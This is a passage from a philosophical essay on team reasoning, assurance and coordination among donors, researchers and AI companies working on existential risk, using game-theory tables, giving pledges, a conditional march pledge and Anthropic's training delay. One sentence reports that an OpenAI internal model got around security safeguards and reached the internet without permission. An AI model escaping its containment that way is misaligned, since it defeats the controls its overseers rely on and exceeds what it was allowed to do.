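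It would be fairer to consider only the people who give or work to reduce existential risk. They all want the risk to fall, partly because of how the group was chosen, but they can still disagree about what to do. A donor who counts only people alive today can disagree with one who also counts trillions of future people about how many bednets to give up to reduce the risk. Since existential risk includes the permanent loss of a good future, they may also disagree about whether to worry more about extinction or a dictatorship that never ends.

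The dispute over whether to pause AI development looks like a deeper split. *Polls on De Accelerating AI* reports votes from 39 effective altruists, of whom 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), 26% favored a pause now in some form, and 21% favored a pause if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached. Another 31% preferred some other regulation, 5% were neutral and 5% wanted to speed AI up. In a companion poll on another forum, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, respondents leaned toward a global pause now or soon. These samples are small and self-selected, so they are weak evidence of how common each view is, but they confirm that people in these circles hold all of these views.

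Some people in the existential risk community think that what others see as their part in the best plan is harmful. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with people in the field about what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Common answers included supporting the leading AI companies, and so encouraging a race between them, and campaigning for an unhelpful pause. The interviewees were not necessarily representative.

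This can happen even when people share an objective. Suppose Anna and Ben both want only to reduce a 10% risk of catastrophe. Anna believes that if they both campaign for a pause, the risk will fall to 6%, and that if they both work on safety inside AI companies, it will fall to 8%. Ben believes the reverse. They agree that splitting up would leave it at 9%, because each would partly undo the other's work. If each does their part in the plan they think is best, Anna campaigns, Ben joins a company, and they get the result both consider the worst of the three.

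Anna and Ben share an objective, and each may see the pair as a single agent. But they lack an agreed best profile, which the schema for team reasoning also requires. They would do better to toss a coin and both follow the result, since each would then expect a risk of 7%. However, tossing a coin is a way of making a joint decision, so they would first have to become something like a collective.

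In other cases the strategies don't interfere with each other, and a team may want some members on each. The director of a medical laboratory who isn't sure which of two treatments will work can assign half of her staff to each, and nobody will doubt that they are one team. Respondents to the companion poll showed some tolerance of this kind, agreeing fairly strongly that it is acceptable to work on safety at both the safer and the less safe AI companies. But someone who thinks AGI is worth building for its benefits and someone who thinks nobody should ever build it may want different futures, and dividing the work between them won't resolve that disagreement.

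Members may not know how much they agree. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, say that many people they talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood on the issues in their polls. The simple schema requires the best plan to be common knowledge, which it can't be if people can't tell what the others think.

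### Which groups qualify

A research team is the clearest case of a "we". Eight people with a manager, a budget and a weekly meeting meet Lawford-Smith's conditions, and their project gives them a shared objective even if their reasons for working on it differ. They can ask "what should we do?" and get an answer that gives each of them a part. But a team that costs $2 million would lower the risk by only 1 in 50 million on Kosonen's figures, or 1 in a million if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% rather than 0.1%. Both are below Condorcet's threshold, so a member who ignores probabilities that small would ignore the team's effect as well as their own.

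A circle of donors qualifies as a "we" if they decide together where their money goes. Donors who only discuss their giving are a coalition at most, though they may still identify with one another. To reach Condorcet's threshold, a circle needs about $690 million if the risk is 0.1%, but only about $14 million if it is 5%. A few rich people could give the smaller sum, as could 1,400 donors like Shivani, if that many people could still decide as one group.

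A large foundation may satisfy both requirements. It has a decision procedure, and if it spends $1 billion on AI safety, its chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. An employee who sees the foundation's choices as "ours" can properly consider that chance as "ours" too. Supporting the same causes isn't enough for Shivani to do the same, because she has no part in the foundation's plan unless it gives her one.

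The leaders of the movement's organizations are a borderline case of a "we". In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 people who attended a meeting of such leaders answered questions about the funding core organizations needed and the skills that would be most valuable to the community. They have practice in thinking about what the whole community needs. But each also has an organization to run and may go back to asking what is best for it.

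AI safety researchers form a coalition with a broad common aim but no common plan. They are more accurately described as several overlapping groups, such as the people campaigning for a pause and the people trying to make one company's systems safer. A researcher could reason as a member of any of these groups, and her choice of group would affect her conclusions.

The people who give or work to reduce existential risk are a still looser group. Some of them may well see the group as a single agent, and under Bacharach's theory they could form a team even if the others don't. But no survey shows how many such members there are, and they disagree about too much for a common plan to be obvious. The evidence doesn't justify treating the whole community as a "we" whose chance can be used in place of Shivani's.

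Humanity as a whole has the largest chance of averting an existential catastrophe, but it also has the weakest claim to be a team. It is a combination on Collins's account, and most of its members have never considered what they would have to do.

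## Whether donors and researchers have assurance about one another

A donor may think of the people working on existential risk as "us" without knowing whether they think of her the same way. On Bacharach's theory, she can still act if she has a fair estimate of how many do. On Sugden's theory, she needs assurance, which Gold and Sugden trace to public commitments or repeated experience of a practice. How much she can learn from either source depends on exactly what people have promised or done.

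### What a giving pledge promises

The best-known commitment in these circles is the 10% Pledge, which the charity Giving What We Can launched in 2009. By August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge*, 11,153 people from 118 countries had taken it. Another 1,603 were trying a version with a percentage and period they choose, and 22 had promised to give away everything above an allowance they set.

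The pledge in Giving What We Can's *Pledge Information* commits members to giving at least a tenth of their earnings, until they retire, to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others". It is written in the first person singular throughout, and no member's promise depends on anyone else's, so each would still owe a tenth if the other 11,152 all quit. Sugden's team reasoner, by contrast, commits herself to acting only when she has assurance about the others.

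The pledge also leaves the choice of cause to each member. *Giving What We Can*, an account of how the wording has changed, reports that opening the pledge to all causes was very controversial, because people feared it would dilute what the organization stood for. In favor of the change, a lifelong promise to one cause fits poorly with a movement that wants people to follow the evidence, and a pledge that everyone can support has value. But the wider wording is less useful to anyone looking for assurance. A member who buys bednets every year and one who funds AI safety every year are both keeping their word, so Shivani can't tell from a name on the list which of them she is dealing with.

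Nobody has promised to put any particular share of the pledgers' money into AI safety, so how long they would take to fund a given reduction in risk depends on what each of them chooses. Suppose the average pledger earns $70,000 and gives $7,000, for a total of about $78 million a year. On Kosonen's figures, it costs about $690 million to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by as much as Condorcet's threshold. The pledgers would need nearly nine years to give that much if every dollar went to AI safety, and nearly ninety if a tenth did. If the risk is 5% instead of 0.1%, a tenth of their giving would be enough in under two years.

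Giving What We Can calculates that if the richest 1% of the world gave 10% for two years, they would raise $3.6 trillion, enough to end extreme poverty for at least a year, double research on clean energy and dramatically increase funding for AI safety, among much else. That combination of actions is a profile in the team reasoner's sense, and a very good one. But the richest 1% are about 80 million people, and even if every pledger were among them, the pledgers would be only 1 in 7,000. The calculation may well inspire someone to sign the pledge, but it gives her no evidence about whether the rest of the 80 million will give.

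The Giving What We Can pledge gives fairly good assurance that members will donate, and some assurance that they will look for effective charities. Because the organization normally publishes members' names, they can also know that they belong to the same group, which mattered in Guala and colleagues' experiment. But the pledge doesn't show how members reason, since someone could take it because she wants to do her share of a common effort, because she has worked out what her own money can do, or because her husband took it.

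### Pledges that wait for numbers

The pledge in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from the campaign If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, works much more like the treaties in Gold and Sugden's analogy. People who sign promise to march in Washington, DC, for an international ban on building AI substantially smarter than any human, but the promise takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. The campaigners explain that a large march can be very powerful but a small one can send the wrong message, and that they will turn to other strategies if too few people sign.

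By May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, and 1,896 had signed up to hear about the march. Even if the two groups didn't overlap and everyone in them pledged, the total would be under 3% of what the march needs. Adding every member of Giving What We Can would bring it to 14%. Without a threshold, campaigners can march at once but in far smaller numbers. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) announced a protest at three AI companies' offices in San Francisco in March 2026. He expected about 140 people and thought it would be the largest AI safety protest yet in the United States.

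In *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, the designer of the pledge page explains that a conditional promise is easy to make because it commits the signer to nothing unless the march happens. At the time of writing, 711 people had signed. The designer wanted to pass 1,000, guessing that this was roughly where newcomers would start to think the march might happen. A public running total also works somewhat like an announcement to a whole room, because visitors can tell that the others see the same number.

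A full list of 100,000 names would satisfy only part of Sugden's schema. It would show that the signers are willing to act if enough others act, which is the conditional form his theory requires, but not that they see themselves as a single agent or endorse team reasoning. A person who asks only "what should I do?" also has good reason to sign if she would enjoy, or see the point of, a large march. The same is true of the ten donors' all-or-nothing pledge to fund the institute.

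The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that supports the march, also tells readers that because the march will go ahead only with 100,000 pledges, "you can be sure your presence will count". This is true if counting means taking part in something that works, but doubtful if it means making a difference, because legislators would hardly notice whether 100,000 people came or 99,999. A marcher who ignores small probabilities would be like the asteroid operator who has promised to fire, and would see no benefit in making a long journey.

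The condition also counts pledges, and some people who pledge may not march. The organizers aim to give at least a month's notice, but one commenter on the designer's post objected that even then fewer than half of all days would be feasible. The designer expected many signers to mean something like "80% likely to attend". If each signer attends with probability 0.8, 100,000 pledges produce about 80,000 marchers, and it takes about 125,000 pledges to get 100,000. If the probability is 0.5, it takes about 200,000. In groups this large, chance absences nearly average out, so the organizers could correct for them if they knew the rate, but a train strike or a badly chosen date would be harder to allow for.

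A pledge that gave Sugden's kind of assurance would need different wording. It might say, "We are trying to save as many lives as possible between us, and I will do my part in the plan that achieves this if the rest of you will do yours." Ten people could sincerely sign that, but a hundred thousand would first need a way to find out what the plan was.

### Showing willingness

Anyone can type a promise into a web page, so a cautious donor may want better evidence that the others are willing. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins argues that people who want to do as much good as possible have reason to provide such evidence. Her example is a Stag Hunt in which either hunter can catch rabbits, the smaller prey, alone. Each hunter cares equally about their own welfare and the other's, so each cares about the total.

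| | The other hunts stags | The other hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stags | 10 | 3 |
| You hunt rabbits | 3 | 6 |

If the other hunter hunts stags with probability p, hunting stags gives an expected total of 3 + 7p and hunting rabbits gives 6 − 3p, so stags are better when p is above 0.3. Collins puts the threshold at about 0.41, but her own totals give 0.3. Two well-meaning hunters who each reasonably expect the other to hunt rabbits will both hunt rabbits, for a total of 6 instead of 10.

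For Collins, the stag is reform of international institutions, and the rabbits are donations to charities that make incremental improvements. Regan thought that how cooperative utilitarians identify one another "simply does not matter, in theory", but Collins thinks it matters a great deal. If someone visibly hunts rabbits every day, the others have reason to expect that to continue, and so to hunt rabbits themselves. The ten donors could be stuck in this way, since every year of buying bednets makes the institute look less likely.

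She recommends signals that are "persistent, consistent, and insistent", such as joining unions or parties, demonstrating, or giving to organizations that press for reform, even where one's own contribution seems unlikely to achieve much directly. Announcing once that one will work for reform if everyone else does is not enough. In her game, if p is 0.25, the hunter does best with rabbits, for a total of 5.25. If a season of visibly sharpening spears would raise p to 0.5, the hunter could hunt stags for a total of 6.5. The signal is then worth sending if it reduces her total by less than 1.25.

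Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has suggested that such cases are rare in real life because people can simply talk to each other. Collins replies that communication is the difficulty, because the people concerned are varied, from trade unionists to donors. Peter Singer has pointed out that effective altruists already organize together through their charities, but to Collins this looks like rabbit hunting on a large scale. Another objection is that nobody agrees on where the stags are. Collins answers that the payoffs already include the cost of finding them, weighted by the chance of success, so the critic is claiming that stags are worth less than 10. That is a fair reply about her game, but real donors who doubt that value still have nothing to coordinate on.

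How people interpret a signal also depends on who they are. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, which discusses a conference for people who campaign to pause AI, describes a suspicion that much technical safety work is really work on making AI more capable, or depends too heavily on AI companies for computing power and access to models. A safety researcher who turns down a better-paid job to join an AI company may believe she is showing her commitment, but some campaigners will take her move as evidence that she isn't on their side.

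A hunter, like the hiker who asks her companion for help, can send such a signal without reasoning as "we". Donors could therefore learn from such signals whom to count on without learning who, if anyone, is a team reasoner.

### Two funders and one gap

Experience of a practice can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a safety project has a funding gap of $1 million, and two foundations each have $1 million left to spend. Each values the project at 4. Each also has a favorite cause that the other doesn't care about, on which the first half-million dollars is worth 2 to it and the second is worth 1. A foundation can *share*, which means offering half the project's funding and paying the rest too if the other gives nothing. Or it can *hold out* and spend everything on its favorite cause.

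| Foundation A | Foundation B | Value to A | Value to B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shares | Holds out | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Holds out | Shares | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Holds out | Holds out | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Gold and Sugden discuss a game with this structure, known as Hawk–Dove, in which each of two people either offers to share a resource or demands all of it. When neither player randomizes, the game has two Nash equilibria. In each, one player gives way, which here means that one foundation pays for everything. If each foundation holds out half the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy, but the project goes unfunded one time in four and each foundation gets 5 on average instead of 6.

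Suppose that B has paid the whole cost of every such project for ten years. A holds out because it expects B to pay, and B pays because it expects A to hold out. Gold and Sugden raise a case like this against the philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller's account of joint intention. On their account, roughly, two people jointly intend something if each intends to do a certain part, believes that the other will do theirs, believes that the other believes this, and so on. A and B seem to meet these conditions, although each is only making the best of what the other does. Tuomela and Miller add conditions that may be meant to exclude such cases, but Gold and Sugden find it unclear how they would. After ten years, each foundation can predict perfectly what the other will do, but neither has any reason to think that the other is a team reasoner.

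A record of sharing would be better evidence, because a foundation that feels sure the other will fund its half can get 7 instead of 6 by withholding its own. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because foundations expect to meet again, so A may share this year to keep B's cooperation next year. The strongest evidence would come from a foundation that was about to shut down and still shared its last funding gap.

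Negotiation can also take the place of assurance here. A can announce that it will pay half if B does, and otherwise nothing. If B believes this, it will share the cost, because sharing gives it 6 and refusing gives it 3. But B may not believe it, since if B refuses, A would rather pay for the whole project and get 4 than let it fail and get 3. A funder that has walked away from a good project before will find it easier to convince its partners that it would do so again.

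Team reasoners would both share the cost, because that gives the pair the highest average payoff. One payer is better for the pair than none, so Bacharach's team reasoners would pay even if their partner was unlikely to. Sugden's might leave the project unfunded because they lack assurance that their partner would pay.

If the two foundations had exactly the same values, they would have no conflict over which of them paid. They would only have to make sure that exactly one of them did, which they could settle with a phone call. Thousands of small donors with the same values can't coordinate so easily. Each may assume that a large foundation will fill any important gap, while the foundation's staff may assume that small donors will fill the smaller ones.

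### A delay that did not wait for rivals

AI companies have a harder assurance problem, because each risks losing ground to the others if it slows down. Late in November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several steps that his company, Anthropic, had taken towards slowing development. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the quality of its alignment.

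This delay doesn't depend on what rivals do. Amodei calls Anthropic's steps voluntary and unilateral, though he hopes other companies will follow. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that any extension would depend on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress by January. Amodei also acknowledges the competitive disadvantage, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

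Anthropic wants others to be bound too before it makes larger sacrifices. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), it supported a pause in AI development only if several well-resourced companies in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* but committed Anthropic unconditionally to only one, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two, industry-wide limits on the rate of progress and coordination between governments, require others to agree. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, but Gangwar reports that Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days. A law would bind every company it covers, so each could wait longer without falling behind the others.

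None of this is evidence of team reasoning. Amodei's reasons for the delay concern the standard of safety Anthropic should meet. When he discusses Anthropic's influence on other companies, he relies on competition, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Rivals can respond to this competition without seeing themselves as part of a "we".

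Matching decisions also don't show that companies have a joint plan. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. Anthropic, a competitor, slowed down within three months of OpenAI, by its own account without an incident.

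A reader of StanislavKrym's post argued against going further alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% if a rival does. Anthropic would then lower humanity's chances by stopping alone. If we add that everyone slowing down together would raise the chance to 90%, the companies are in a Stag Hunt too.

Outsiders also struggle to judge how much a unilateral step signals. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay after such a public statement. Evaluators with access like an employee's could judge this more reliably, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to a slower pace. They would give rivals assurance about one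 another's conduct, which is the main thing an agreement between competitors needs.

### Whether the willing know the best plan

Assurance is of little use to people who don't know what they are supposed to do. The readers who discussed the march mostly shared its broad aim, and several had signed, but they disagreed about almost every part of the plan. Some wanted to hold it in San Francisco, New York or London, where more supporters live, instead of Washington. Some wanted to start with 10,000 people because they thought a modest march would attract a larger one. The designer replied that a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000, and would use up favors from famous people that the organizers would rather ask for only once. Others objected to the wording, including one who had signed despite rejecting the campaign's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone.

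Discussion helped a little. After an exchange with the designer, one reader who had favored San Francisco accepted Washington, because the point was to reach policymakers. In the same discussion, a reader who couldn't tell whether 100,000 was the best threshold concluded that it probably was, because the number was already in place and people were already pledging. That is a sensible way to coordinate, but it is closer to Sugden's later premise, that people follow a mutually beneficial practice, than to his original one, that they have common reason to believe one profile is best.

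The disagreements are wider among people who have made different commitments. MIRI calls for an urgent international pause on frontier AI. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants companies to keep building at a careful pace. Like Anna and Ben, both sides could sincerely offer to do their part in the best plan and still have no shared plan, because they disagree about which plan is best.

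### Conditions by theory and size of group

The table below applies the two theories to groups of three sizes. "Unmet" means that members lack good evidence that the condition holds, though it might still hold.

Members of a research team have some assurance about one another because they see one another at work. But this assurance is only partial when it comes to how their colleagues reason, because a salary explains why people do their parts about as well as team reasoning does. Ten donors who decide together can ask one another directly how they reason, though they may find several plans equally good. In the community as a whole, members can't learn from either the 10% Pledge or the pledge to march how many of the others see the community as a single agent.

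| Theory | Condition | Research team of eight | Ten donors who decide together | Everyone working on or funding existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Members see the group as a single agent | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Both | The group has one objective | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Both | Members know which plan is best | Met | Partly met | Unmet |
| Bacharach | Members can estimate ω, the chance that another member identifies with the group | Met | Met | Unmet |
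| Sugden | Members have assurance that the others identify with the group | Met | Met | Unmet |
| Sugden | Members have assurance that the others endorse team reasoning and act on it | Partly met | Partly met | Unmet |
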